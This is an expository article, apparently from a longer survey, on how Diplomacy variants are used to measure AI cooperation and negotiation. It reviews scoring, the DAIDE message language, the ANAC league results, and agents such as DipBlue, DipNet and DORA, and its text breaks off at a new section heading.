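# Diplomacy variants for measuring cooperation and negotiation

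## The rules of Diplomacy and the skills its score mixes together

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs one of Europe's great powers in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer created it in 1954 and released it commercially in 1959. Like many war games, it has armies, fleets and a map, but it has no dice, and the players spend much of their time talking. They form alliances, trade promises about their next moves, and often break them. AI researchers have worked on the game since the 1980s, because a program that plays it well has to cope with players who are partners one year and enemies the next.

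This mixture of skills also makes results hard to interpret. A player may win by negotiating well, moving armies well, lying at the right moment, or drawing a strong country. Researchers have therefore built variants that change a rule or two at a time to find out which skill a score reflects.

### The standard rules

Under the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players draw the seven powers at random: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Turkey. Nothing after that depends on chance. The map has 34 supply centers, which are marked provinces that support armies and fleets. Each power starts with three centers and a unit on each, except Russia, which starts with four. The other twelve start unowned. A power may keep only as many units as it has centers, so capturing centers lets it build more units for further conquest.

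The first player to hold 18 of the 34 centers wins. Players who still hold centers can also agree to a draw. A group short of time can stop after a fixed number of turns or hours and give the victory to whoever holds the most centers. "Standard Diplomacy" here means the ordinary seven-player game with 18 centers as the goal.

A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may go into another room in pairs, sign documents, spread rumors or eavesdrop. Then everyone secretly writes one order for each of their units, and the players reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can carry an army across the water. In winter, after the fall turn, players compare how many centers and units each power has. A power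 with more centers than units may build units, but only in its home provinces. A power with too many units must disband the excess. Players may not talk while writing winter orders.

Agreements made in negotiation, even written ones, "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". One of the rulebook's diagrams shows a player lying. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, then orders it to hold, so the two German units ordered to advance stay where they are.

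Players call messages "press". In full press they may send each other any private message in ordinary language, in no-press they send none, and in restricted press they must use a fixed formal language or protocol.

### An attack on Burgundy

All units are equally strong, and a province has room for only one. Suppose a German army is holding in Burgundy, in eastern France, and France wants it out. If France attacks with only its army in Marseilles, the strengths are equal, so the attack bounces and both armies stay where they were. If France also orders its army in Gascony to support the move from Marseilles, the attack has a strength of two. The army from Marseilles takes Burgundy, and the German army must retreat or disband. The army in Gascony uses its turn to give support, so it does not move.

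Without the army in Gascony, France has only the army in Marseilles to attack with. But England can order its army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, to support the move from Marseilles, and the German army is dislodged as before. A unit can support any player's unit, and that player cannot refuse the support.

This arrangement can easily fail, though. England's order must match the French one exactly, because support for an attack from Paris has no effect if the attack comes from Marseilles. So the two players must agree on the details beforehand, but each then writes orders in secret. England can promise its support to France and give it to the German army instead, in which case France attacks with a strength of one against two. Germany can also cut the English support by attacking Belgium from the Ruhr, even if that attack fails.

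A power with three or four units and several neighbors seldom has a spare army at the right border, so it needs help from another power's army. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as almost essential to victory, although only one player can win.

### What goes into a win

Winning depends partly on tactical skill, which means choosing good unit orders given what one expects the other players to do. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a unit has 26 possible orders on average. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of legal actions in a turn at 10^21 or more, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. A program that chooses among these better than its rivals will beat them even without negotiating.

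But a player's best order depends on the other players' orders, which nobody has seen yet. Germany should attack Belgium if it expects England to help France, and should use the unit for something else if it doesn't. Gray and colleagues point out that good play may even have to be partly random, since a predictable player is easy to counter. Predicting the other players is therefore a separate skill, and a player can be good at it but poor at tactics.

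A player also has to notice that the armies in Marseilles and Belgium could work together. Two units with 26 possible orders each have 676 combinations, most of them useless. Finding the good one is a search problem, but getting England to agree to it takes persuasion, particularly if Germany is making England a rival offer. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) studies persuasion by sorting messages by tactic, such as discussing a move or reassuring the recipient, and comparing the tactics with success in the game.

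Players also have to judge when to break a promise. They need help to survive but, as the rulebook warns, have to win alone in the end. A player who betrays an ally in the second year may not find another. Staying loyal to the end can earn a share of a draw, but a player who does so is unlikely to reach 18 centers.

Winning also depends partly on which power a player is assigned. In the more than 150,000 human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won 7.2 percent of the time and Italy 3.6 percent. Austria was defeated in 48 percent of games and France in 26 percent. Geography also affects which losing powers survive. When Austria won, England was still on the board in 79 percent of games and Turkey in 15 percent.

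A win rate adds all of this together, so a good tactician who never negotiates and a mediocre one who is very persuasive could finish a tournament with the same score. The easiest factor to control is which power a player is assigned. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a test of language models in full press, had selected models play France in 20 games against the same set of opponents. This removes the luck of the assignment but leaves the other factors mixed together.

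### Why the total score cannot measure cooperation

In game theory, a zero-sum game has a fixed total payoff, so whatever one player gains the others lose. The total doesn't have to be zero. Two people dividing ten dollars are in a zero-sum game because the amount is fixed. In a general-sum game the total can change. For example, two farmers who share a harvester can both end up richer.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off, like two children swapping lunches because each prefers the other's. An outcome that allows no such improvement is Pareto-efficient. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. For example, where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Two shops may both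 open on Sundays because each would lose customers to the other by closing alone, even though both owners would rather have the day off.

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". England's promise about its army in Belgium is an example.

Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum because there is one victory to hand out. Draws divide the same victory into pieces. Under draw-size scoring the survivors get equal shares, while other systems divide the points in proportion to centers held, or to the squares of those numbers:

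$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centers player $i$ controls. Take a draw among three survivors with 15, 12 and 7 centers:

| Centers held | Equal shares | In proportion to centers | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of scoring system matters a great deal to the player with seven centers and may well change how people play, but it doesn't change the bottom row.

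The score in Standard Diplomacy cannot measure cooperation among all seven players. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) observe in *Welfare Diplomacy* that every way of playing the standard game is Pareto-efficient and that the sum of the players' expected scores never changes. When seven copies of one agent play each other, a test known as self-play, their average score is therefore one seventh, about 14.3 percent, whether they cooperate or betray each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict as an outcome that falls short of Pareto efficiency in a setting of partly shared interests. By that definition, even a seven-way war in Standard Diplomacy would not count as conflict, because the score does not record any waste.

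Talk can matter in Diplomacy, even though the game is zero-sum, because some of its seven players can share interests. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk* that messages in a zero-sum game carry no information in equilibrium, and that they can be informative only when the interests of sender and receiver partly align. The interests of two players dividing a fixed total never align, but with seven players, England and France can both gain from the fall of Burgundy while Germany loses. Gray and colleagues can therefore fairly call Diplomacy zero-sum, which describes all seven players together, while Kramár and colleagues call it a mixed-motive game, one with both shared and opposed interests, which describes almost any pair of players.

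One could instead measure cooperation between pairs of powers. Paquette and colleagues, for instance, looked at how often one power's units supported another's. But every successful alliance in Diplomacy comes at another power's expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others, and in Standard Diplomacy it can hardly be used for anything else. An agent with a high count of supports might be a good partner, or it might be leading a group against another player.

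### An agent that always disarms

Scoring that rewards peace removes the fixed total, but it can make an agent that disarms unconditionally look like a superb cooperator. Suppose each player earns, every year, one point per supply center it holds minus one point per unit it has on the board. Suppose also that an agent disbands all its units in the first winter, whatever happens. Seven copies of this agent, holding four centers each, earn four points apiece every year, 28 in total, and none of them attacks another.

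If one player is an aggressor that keeps four armies and takes four undefended centers a year, then by the third year it holds 16 centers and earns 12 points, and three of its neighbors have nothing. All the players together earn 24 points. The disarmers are vulnerable because they don't change their behavior when attacked.

Three properties come apart in this example:

- Cooperative capability is skill at achieving goals shared with others. Mukobi and colleagues include finding plans that benefit everyone, designing agreements that the parties have reason to keep, and settling disputes over which of several good agreements to adopt.
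- Cooperative inclination is a tendency to act peacefully or helpfully, with or without that skill. Researchers also call it a propensity or disposition.
- Exploitability is how much a player or coalition can gain by departing from the way the others play. Mukobi and colleagues turn this into a formal measure, which for a single departing player is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

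The disarmer has a strong inclination to cooperate but very little capability, and it is highly exploitable. A second agent might disarm just as early but watch its neighbors, rebuild as soon as one of them keeps its armies, and persuade the others to rebuild too. Against copies of itself, it would earn the same four points a year as the disarmer, so self-play alone could not distinguish the two. A third agent might have the capability without the inclination, negotiating disarmament treaties brilliantly and using them to get its neighbors to leave their borders undefended before it attacks.

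The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. It asks applicants not to confuse cooperativeness with pure altruism, since few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli adds that an agent may look cooperative merely because it is bad at pursuing its own goals. If an agent never attacks only because it cannot plan an attack, a more competent successor may behave quite differently.

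### Three things a variant can change

Diplomacy variants differ first in what players may say. Kramár and colleagues stress that the move phase is identical with messages (press) and without them (no-press), so messages can affect the game only by leading players to choose different orders. If the same agents do better when they can talk, the improvement comes from talking. Restricted press lies in between and lets programs propose deals without having to write or understand ordinary prose.

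Designers can also decide whether promises are binding. A binding contract limits the orders its parties may give, so they cannot break it. In the Burgundy example, England's army in Belgium would have to support the French attack, and France would only need to judge whether the deal was good. If the promise were not binding, France would also have to judge whether England would keep it.

Even a modest change to the scoring can make the players' combined score vary. *Democratizing Diplomacy* scores a model by adding its years of survival to its supply centers, with a bonus for an early win. Seven players who all survive to the final year therefore earn more in total than a group that loses three players along the way. In Welfare Diplomacy, a variant by Mukobi and colleagues, players earn Welfare Points equal to their centers minus their units, as in the disarmament example. The game ends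 after a set number of years and has no winner.

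## Negotiation contests with fixed tactics, 1988 to 2019

Diplomat, by the computer scientists Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann, was one of the first Diplomacy programs that could negotiate. *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* (1988) describes how the program makes proposals to other powers, evaluates the ones it receives, and checks relations among the other players for signs that a dangerous coalition is forming. It does this with rules of thumb specific to Diplomacy.

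Diplomat proposes plans written in a formal language, and the other player can accept or reject them. In a paper on how the program evaluates these plans, Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann compare their problem with earlier work on labor disputes. In Diplomacy, no mediator is available, players may break their promises, and a program has to consider what coalitions the other players might form.

The 1988 paper reports that Diplomat's play was hard to tell from a human's, and *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) reports that it consistently played better than human players. But Diplomat also chose the orders for its own units, so its results depended on tactics as well as negotiation. Separating the two would require comparing Diplomat with a copy that gives orders in the same way but sends no messages. The contests of 2017 to 2019 made this kind of comparison for other programs.

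### The DAIDE language

In January 2002 a group of programmers started the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), which gave programs a way to communicate with each other. A central server runs the game, and each program connects to it over a network. David Norman, who wrote the server, explains in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* that programs previously had no easy way to compete without human help. One earlier program, SeaNail, needed a person to enter who was allied with whom.

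Programs send press as sequences of three-letter codes. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* divides the language into levels, each of which includes everything below it:

| Level | What players can newly discuss |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (no-press) |
| 10 | Peace, alliances and draws |
| 20 | Orders for particular units, and demilitarized zones |
| 30 | Packages of several arrangements |
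| 40 | Who should get which supply centers |
| 50 | Packages inside other packages |
| 60 | Questions and demands |
| 70 | Requests for suggestions |
| 80 | Accusations of breaking one's word |
| 90 | Future turns |
| 100 | Conditions ("if you do this, then...") |
| 110 | Favors owed, and control of another power's units |
| 120 | Forwarding of messages |
| 130 | Reasons for a belief or proposal |
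| 8000 | Anything, in ordinary language |

In the attack on Burgundy from the previous section, France could ask for England's help with a level 20 message:

`PRP (XDO ((ENG AMY BEL) SUP (FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR))`

PRP means "propose" and XDO marks an order that somebody should give. The rest is the order, which has the English army in Belgium support the French army in Marseilles in its move to Burgundy. The message contains every detail that the two players' orders have to match. England can accept, refuse, answer that the matter is none of France's business, or answer that it doesn't understand the message.

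At level 30, France could offer something in return by joining two orders with AND, so that England must accept or reject both. But England may not need any help this turn. France needs level 90 to promise a favor for next spring, and level 110, which has a code for "France owes England", to promise a favor to be decided later.

Orders are precise, but the DAIDE document says that concepts such as "peace" have only a vague definition, so each programmer has to define them. *Coding Press* gives the rules for a program called Albert. Another power breaks the peace if it moves into a province containing one of Albert's units or centers, or into certain neighboring provinces, such as Wales when Albert plays England. Albert treats this as an act of war and cancels all its other agreements with that power. A program with a looser definition of peace might enter Wales without counting the move as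 a breach, and Albert would still treat it as an act of war.

A program that accepts a proposal doesn't have to carry it out. At level 80, the language lets a player ask another to explain orders that contradict an earlier message, and lets the other player apologize.

Most programs used very little of this language, which is of little help to a program that can't work out what a deal is worth. Norman's own DumbBot, which took 15 hours to write, doesn't negotiate at all, yet it became a common benchmark because it beat several more elaborate programs. In 2015, Albert was the only available program that could handle level 30.

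### One tactician for every negotiator

DipGame, a platform from the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, used DAIDE's server to process moves but had its own language for messages. The institute later extended DipGame into BANDANA, a Java framework for building programs that negotiate, with a new negotiation server and a simpler language. The institute's *BANDANA* page offers the framework and a tutorial on writing an agent and running a tournament.

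BANDANA's standard agent, D-Brane, chooses unit orders but doesn't negotiate by itself. Researchers can add a negotiation algorithm to it. This algorithm can query D-Brane's tactical module for the orders it would choose without any agreements. The algorithm then exchanges proposals with the other players, and the module chooses orders that comply with any resulting deals.

Suppose France's negotiator learns that France's tactical module plans to attack Burgundy from Marseilles. The negotiator asks England to support the attack from Belgium. If England accepts, its tactical module must order that support, and France's module can rely on it. If England refuses, France's module gives the same orders it would have given without the request.

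D-Brane can also play without a negotiator, which allows a comparison that Diplomat did not. If D-Brane does better with a negotiator than without one in the same position, the improvement comes from the deals. Two negotiators can also compete using identical tactics. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind later had more success with a similar separation of negotiation from tactics.

The score still depends on the tactical module as well as the negotiator, because a deal that would be excellent for a strong human player may be worth nothing to a module that can't use it.

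### Three years of the Diplomacy league

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest that began in 2010, added a Diplomacy league in 2017. The organizers describe the league in Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*. Diplomacy interested them because the game is too complex to calculate the exact value of a deal with a formula, so a negotiator has to estimate it.

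Entrants wrote only the negotiation algorithm and used D-Brane for the rest. Their agents could propose a limited set of deals, such as orders for particular units. The agents always obeyed the deals they made, so agreements were effectively binding.

In 2017 Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita of Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, ranked first of four agents, ahead of Agent Madoff, DDAgent and NaiveThinkerG. But none of the four outperformed D-Brane playing without negotiation. In 2018 the organizers required an entry to beat D-Brane without negotiation in order to win. No entry did, and IIIA-CSIC lists the 2018 challenge as having no winner.

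For 2019 the organizers made the task slightly easier by giving the negotiating agents powers known to work well together. An entry now had to pass two rounds. In the first, four copies of the entry played against three copies of D-Brane that did not negotiate, and had to outperform them. In the second, all the entries played each other, and the winner had to beat every opponent.

Five teams entered, and all five failed the first round, scoring between 14.47 and 14.75 compared with 15.15 for D-Brane. One entry, Biu3141, was then too slow to take part in the second round. The organizers filled the empty places with two agents from earlier years, GamlBot and M@sterMind, and a version of D-Brane that sent no messages.

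The seven scores in the second round add up to 34, the number of supply centers on the map, so they can be read as average centers per agent:

| Agent | Score in round 2 | Its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 ± 0.31 | 4,393 |
| D-Brane (silent) | 5.56 ± 0.27 | none |
| DipBrain | 5.06 ± 0.24 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 ± 0.23 | 9,091 |
| GamlBot | 4.79 ± 0.21 | not listed |
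| BackstabAgent | 4.20 ± 0.25 | 6,585 |
| M@sterMind | 2.83 ± 0.17 | not listed |

Oslo A, by Liora Zaidner and colleagues, was the first agent in the league to clearly outperform all the others in such a round. It didn't win, because it had failed the first round. No agent had passed both rounds, so the organizers used a backup rule and gave the title to the agent with the most accepted proposals, which was Saitama, also by Kawata and Fujita.

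The backup rule rewarded agreement for its own sake. Saitama got more than twice as many proposals accepted as Oslo A but finished with almost two fewer centers. BackstabAgent had the second-most accepted proposals but finished well below the silent agent. The number of deals an agent makes is evidently a poor measure of its negotiating skill, even when no agent can break a deal.

### Why the silent agent was so hard to beat

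Aydoğan and colleagues blame the entries, many of which had bugs and most of which never proposed anything for a future turn. Planning ahead matters because two players can seldom both gain from cooperating in the same turn, so one usually has to help first and get the favor back later. The organizers also conclude that many deals hurt the agents that made them, since several entries scored below D-Brane. They suspect that the competition gave teams too little time for such a complex game.

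Each turn, Oslo A's code used D-Brane to find the moves it would make without any agreements, then asked other players to support those moves. It also included code for accepting proposals and making counteroffers, but bugs stopped that part from working. As a result, Oslo A could receive help but never promised anything in return, so no agreement could harm it.

This also explains why Oslo A failed in the first round, when four copies of it sent each other requests that none could accept and so made no deals.

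That failure serves as an accidental control. With no deals to respect, Oslo A's units should have moved just as D-Brane's would, yet it scored 14.62, about half a point less than D-Brane. The other four entries fell short of D-Brane by 0.40 to 0.68, about as much as the agent with no deals, so it is hard to conclude from this round that their deals did harm. The round does show that four copies of the same agent, playing powers that suit each other, got no visible benefit from negotiating.

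The second round is better evidence that some deals were bad. Oslo A won more centers than the silent agent by asking for free help, and because the number of centers is fixed, its gains had to come from the other players. Some of those players had agreed to use a unit's turn to support Oslo A even though they could get no promise from it in return, and a competent negotiator would have asked what it was getting for this help.

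The organizers found in a separate experiment that coalitions do matter in Diplomacy. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the three years without a success, that players gain little from partners, at least at this level of play.

The weakness seems to have been in the negotiators rather than in the language of deals. The language was rich enough for Oslo A to ask for support and benefit from it, and it also allowed proposals for later turns. Because deals were binding, an agent could have given support in spring in exchange for support in fall without any risk of being cheated, a guarantee human players don't have. The entries mostly ignored this option.

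The tactical module is harder to rule out as a cause. Oslo A shows that D-Brane could benefit from support for a move it had already chosen, but many good deals in Diplomacy require a change of plan. If France and Germany agree to keep out of Burgundy, France gains only if it then sends the army that was guarding the border somewhere useful, such as Spain. If the module doesn't find that move, France gains nothing from the treaty, however skillful its negotiator. France also gains nothing from a favor promised for next year if the module doesn't account for it when positioning units this year.

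One could test this by replacing the negotiators with a planner that controls several powers and picks the best deals the language allows, leaving D-Brane to carry them out. If the planner also failed to beat D-Branes that don't negotiate, the problem would be the language or the module, whereas if it succeeded, the problem would be the submitted negotiators. Without such a test, the results are strong evidence that those negotiators were weak, but only weak evidence about what a good negotiator could have achieved with D-Brane.

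### DipBlue and the value of noticing betrayal

Agents in the league always kept their word, so none of them had to decide whom to trust. An earlier program, DipBlue, did have to decide, because both it and its partners can break their agreements. Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis built it on DipGame, with tactics based on DumbBot's (*DipBlue*, 2015). It can propose peace, alliances and particular orders.

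DipBlue keeps a trust ratio for each opponent, starting at 1. Attacks and broken agreements lower the ratio, while kept agreements and peaceful behavior by neighbors raise it. An attack by a trusted ally lowers it more than the same attack by a known enemy. When DipBlue values possible orders, it gives more weight to requests from players it trusts and less to attacks on them.

Suppose an attack on England is worth 12 points to DipBlue and keeping a promise to England is worth 10. DipBlue divides the value of the attack by its trust ratio for England. If the ratio is 1.5, the attack is worth only 8, so DipBlue keeps its promise. If the ratio later falls to 0.75, the attack is worth 16, so DipBlue breaks the promise. DipBlue can therefore accept a deal while trust is high and break it when trust falls, without a separate plan for betrayal.

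The agent also had simpler versions. NoPress doesn't negotiate. Slave accepts every request and carries it out if it can. Naive makes proposals and judges the ones it receives, but doesn't detect when a partner breaks an agreement. Each test compared average finishing places over 70 games with randomly assigned powers. Seven equal players would each average fourth place.

DipBlue did best when it played alongside one Naive and five DumbBots, because it could betray Naive without consequences. Naive, which negotiated but couldn't detect betrayal, did worse in these games than the non-negotiating NoPress had done alone among DumbBots. When two DipBlues played together, they finished lower than DipBlue had with Naive, but higher than NoPress.

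The paper concludes that betrayal helps the betrayer less when the victim can detect it. This is plausible, but replacing Naive with a second DipBlue changes two things, since the new partner can both detect betrayal and betray. Testing a partner that detects broken promises but always keeps its own would separate the two effects.

Some of the differences are also small. Against six DumbBots, which do not negotiate, DipBlue's average finishing place was 4.63, compared with 4.3 for NoPress. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that DipBlue became too aggressive toward neighbors that attacked it. But the gap could easily be luck, because an average over 70 games has a standard error of roughly a quarter of a place if finishing places vary about as much as they would by chance. Results also depended heavily on the assigned power, with the programs' win rates ranging from 0.36 percent with the worst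 power to 44.5 percent with the best, compared with 7 to 16 percent in human tournaments.

### What players could no longer do

Deals in the league were binding, so agents did not face the risk of broken promises, which ruined Naive and is a large part of what human players worry about. An agent that did well in the league might do very badly in a game where promises can be broken.

The fixed language also removed most persuasion. When England refuses a request, a human playing France can point out that Germany is building fleets, remind England of a past favor, or bluff about an offer from Italy. A league agent could only propose a different deal, so its success depended on finding terms that the other program already rated highly, rather than on changing how that program evaluated the game.

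## Diplomacy without communication, 2019 to 2022

The Diplomacy league gave every agent the same tactics, so that only negotiation could make their results differ. Other researchers removed negotiation instead. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot offer a deal, make a promise or lie in words, so a good score should reflect skill at choosing orders and predicting what the other players will do.

Programs improved quickly at this variant, and by 2022 the best of them played about as well as human experts. They also showed that players still cooperate a good deal when messages are banned, and that a program can play very well with copies of itself but badly with unfamiliar players.

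### What players can still tell each other

Players can still support each other's units. England's army in Belgium can support a French attack on Burgundy without prior agreement if England guesses that France will attack and from where.

Orders can also serve as messages. Paquette and colleagues give the examples of declaring war by moving units into threatening positions, proposing an alliance by supporting another player's unit, and proposing a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. Some games let players submit impossible orders, which they can use as a crude code. A Russian army in St. Petersburg can't support a move from Paris to London, but Russia may order it to do so as a way of telling France to attack England. Other games reject invalid orders, so two no-press experiments can differ in how much communication they allow.

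A support order can serve as a signal, and unlike a message, it uses up a unit's turn. If England supports a French army that nobody is attacking, France therefore has some reason to take the gesture seriously, but it has to guess what England means. England may want an alliance against Germany, or it may only want France to stay away from Belgium.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed several games played by SearchBot, the no-press agent that Gray and colleagues built. In one, SearchBot played Russia, and Goff thought it and Turkey had successfully signaled an alliance through their moves in 1903. Later SearchBot built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. Goff criticized this because an army would have been more useful there and would not have warned Turkey of an attack.

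### DipNet and support between powers

In 2019, Paquette and colleagues released DipNet, a neural network that imitates human players. The human games they collected include 33,279 no-press games and 105,266 with private messages, though not the messages themselves. The network receives the current position and the orders from the previous movement phase, then chooses orders one unit at a time so that later orders can fit the earlier ones. In games held back from training, it predicted 61.3 percent of individual orders correctly when given the human player's actual orders for the preceding units. It predicted a power's complete set of orders correctly 23.5 percent of the time.

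DipNet doesn't calculate where its orders will lead, but imitation was enough to beat the older programs. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 28.9 percent of games, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8 percent.

To study cooperation, Paquette and colleagues counted how many support orders went to another power's unit. They called such a support effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. Multiplying the two percentages gives the number of effective supports for other powers in every 1,000 support orders:

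| Players | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective, per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet, after self-play training | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

People offered each other support about as often without messages as with private ones, but the support was only a third as likely to make a difference. This fits the Burgundy example, where England, without messages, has to guess the details its order must match.

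The comparison probably overstates how much cooperation fails without talk. A support for a unit that nobody attacks counts as ineffective, even if it deterred an attack or began an alliance. Players who cannot send messages have more reason to give such symbolic support. People who choose no-press games may also differ from those who prefer to talk.

The two versions of DipNet show that an agent can win more while cooperating less effectively. Paquette and colleagues trained the imitation network further through self-play, with rewards for gaining centers and for the final result. The new version supported other powers more often, but its support was effective only half as often. Yet one copy of the new version won 14.0 percent of games against six copies of the original, while one copy of the original won only 6.2 percent against six of the new version.

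DipNet also used other players' past orders. A version that saw only the board predicted human orders almost as well, at 60.3 percent, but its effective share of cross-power support fell from 10.2 to 7.5 percent. Last turn's orders apparently help a player work out whom to support and how, as one would expect if they act as signals.

### Sampled best response

A program that copies people will also copy their mistakes. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, improved on imitation by looking one turn ahead. Ideally a program would find its best response, meaning the orders that earn the most on average given how the other six players behave. Diplomacy has far too many possible orders for that, so their method, sampled best response, examines a small selection:

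1. Draw some candidate sets of orders for the player from a network that proposes plausible moves.
2. Draw some sets of orders for the other six players from a network that predicts their play.
3. Combine each candidate with each prediction, apply the rules to find the next position, and use another network to estimate the player's final score from there.
4. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the candidate with the highest average.

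In symbols, the value of a candidate $c$ in position $s$ is

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} v\big(T(s,(c,b_k))\big)$$

where $b_1$ to $b_B$ are the sampled orders of the other players, $T$ gives the position that results from everyone's orders, and $v$ estimates the player's score from that position. Every candidate faces the same samples, so none looks better merely because it drew easier opponents.

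Suppose France has armies in Marseilles and Gascony and wants to drive a German army out of Burgundy. It is considering two sets of orders. In the cautious set, Gascony supports the attack from Marseilles. In the ambitious one, Marseilles attacks without French support while Gascony captures Spain. The estimated scores might be:

| Sampled orders of the others | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
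| England supports the attack from Marseilles | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| England does nothing | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| A second German army supports Burgundy | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.17 |

France plays the cautious orders. If England had supported the attack in two of the three samples instead of one (replacing the second row with a copy of the first), the ambitious orders would have averaged about 0.20 and France would have played them instead. France's choice therefore depends on how much support it expects from England without any communication.

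The method can choose only from the candidate orders, and it does badly if its predictions are wrong. Gray and colleagues tested an agent that played a best response to human-like opponents. It scored 67.3 percent against six DipNets, compared with 51.1 percent for SearchBot. But against six SearchBots it scored 11.1 percent, less than the 14.3 percent that equal players would average. SearchBot reduces this risk by looking for an approximate equilibrium, in which all seven players respond to each other.

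Anthony and colleagues also used sampled best response for training. They began with a network that imitated people and had it play against itself, choosing orders by sampled best response. They then trained the network to predict those choices and the games' results, and repeated the process. Their strongest program, FPPI-2, responds to a mixture of its earlier versions, because responding only to the latest one can make a program cycle through the same strategies. One FPPI-2 scored 19.4 percent against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8 percent against six copies of FPPI-2.

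Training made the agents support other powers' attacks more often than the imitation networks did, and support their units in holding a position less often. The trained agents also intruded more on their neighbors' territory.

FPPI-2's performance against DipNet depended on the source of its candidate orders. FPPI-2 took half its candidates from the network that imitated people. A variant that took them all from its own latest network was about as strong among other trained agents, scoring 17.4 percent compared with FPPI-2's 17.6. Against six DipNets, however, the variant scored 13.2 percent, no better than another DipNet would have done. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the human candidates kept FPPI-2's style close enough to DipNet's to play well against it.

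### DORA among strangers

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, starting with random networks and using no human games.

They first tested the method in a two-player version, France against Austria, with the usual map and goal of 18 centers. Neither player can have an ally, so the game tests tactics and prediction but not cooperation. DORA played 26 games against five leading human players of this version, one of whom ranked first on the website webDiplomacy. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and 73 percent as France, the harder side. Its average score was 78 percent after a correction for luck. It still had weaknesses, since a program trained only to beat DORA won more than 85 percent of their games.

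In the seven-player game, one agent of each kind played against six copies of another kind. Equally strong players would each score 14.3 percent on average. The "human-start agent" in the table used much the same training method as DORA but began with networks that imitated people.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
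| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did worse than average when playing against six copies of the other. A difference in skill could explain one of those low scores but not both, because the stronger agent should have done well against six copies of the weaker one. The last two rows show this even more clearly, since those two agents came from the same training method and differed only in the random numbers used during training, yet each lost badly among copies of the other.

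Bakhtin and colleagues explain the pattern by the need to match orders. Suppose France and England both want Germany out of Burgundy, and either could attack while the other supports:

| | England supports France | England attacks |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | France takes Burgundy | Both attacks fail |
| France supports England | Nobody attacks | England takes Burgundy |

Either successful combination is a Nash equilibrium and can become a habit, like driving on the right. If France always attacks and England always supports, a newcomer playing England with the opposite habit will attack when it should support, however good its tactics are. The players could easily settle this if they could send messages, but otherwise they need a shared convention.

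This problem doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game. Anthony and colleagues note that the solutions of such a game are interchangeable, so a player who has learned one doesn't need to know which one the opponent learned. This explains how the same method could produce one program that beat the best people at the two-player version and another whose play didn't fit with the other players' in the full game.

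The scores are strong evidence that the agents had incompatible habits, but they don't show which habits. Unmatched support is a plausible cause, as are different customs about which neighbor to attack first or when to make peace. To test whether unmatched support was a cause, one could mix agents from the two DORA runs, count how many of their supports for each other match a real move, and compare this with games among copies from one run.

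More training did not solve the problem and could make it worse. The human-start agent scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4 percent after 300,000.

### Games against people

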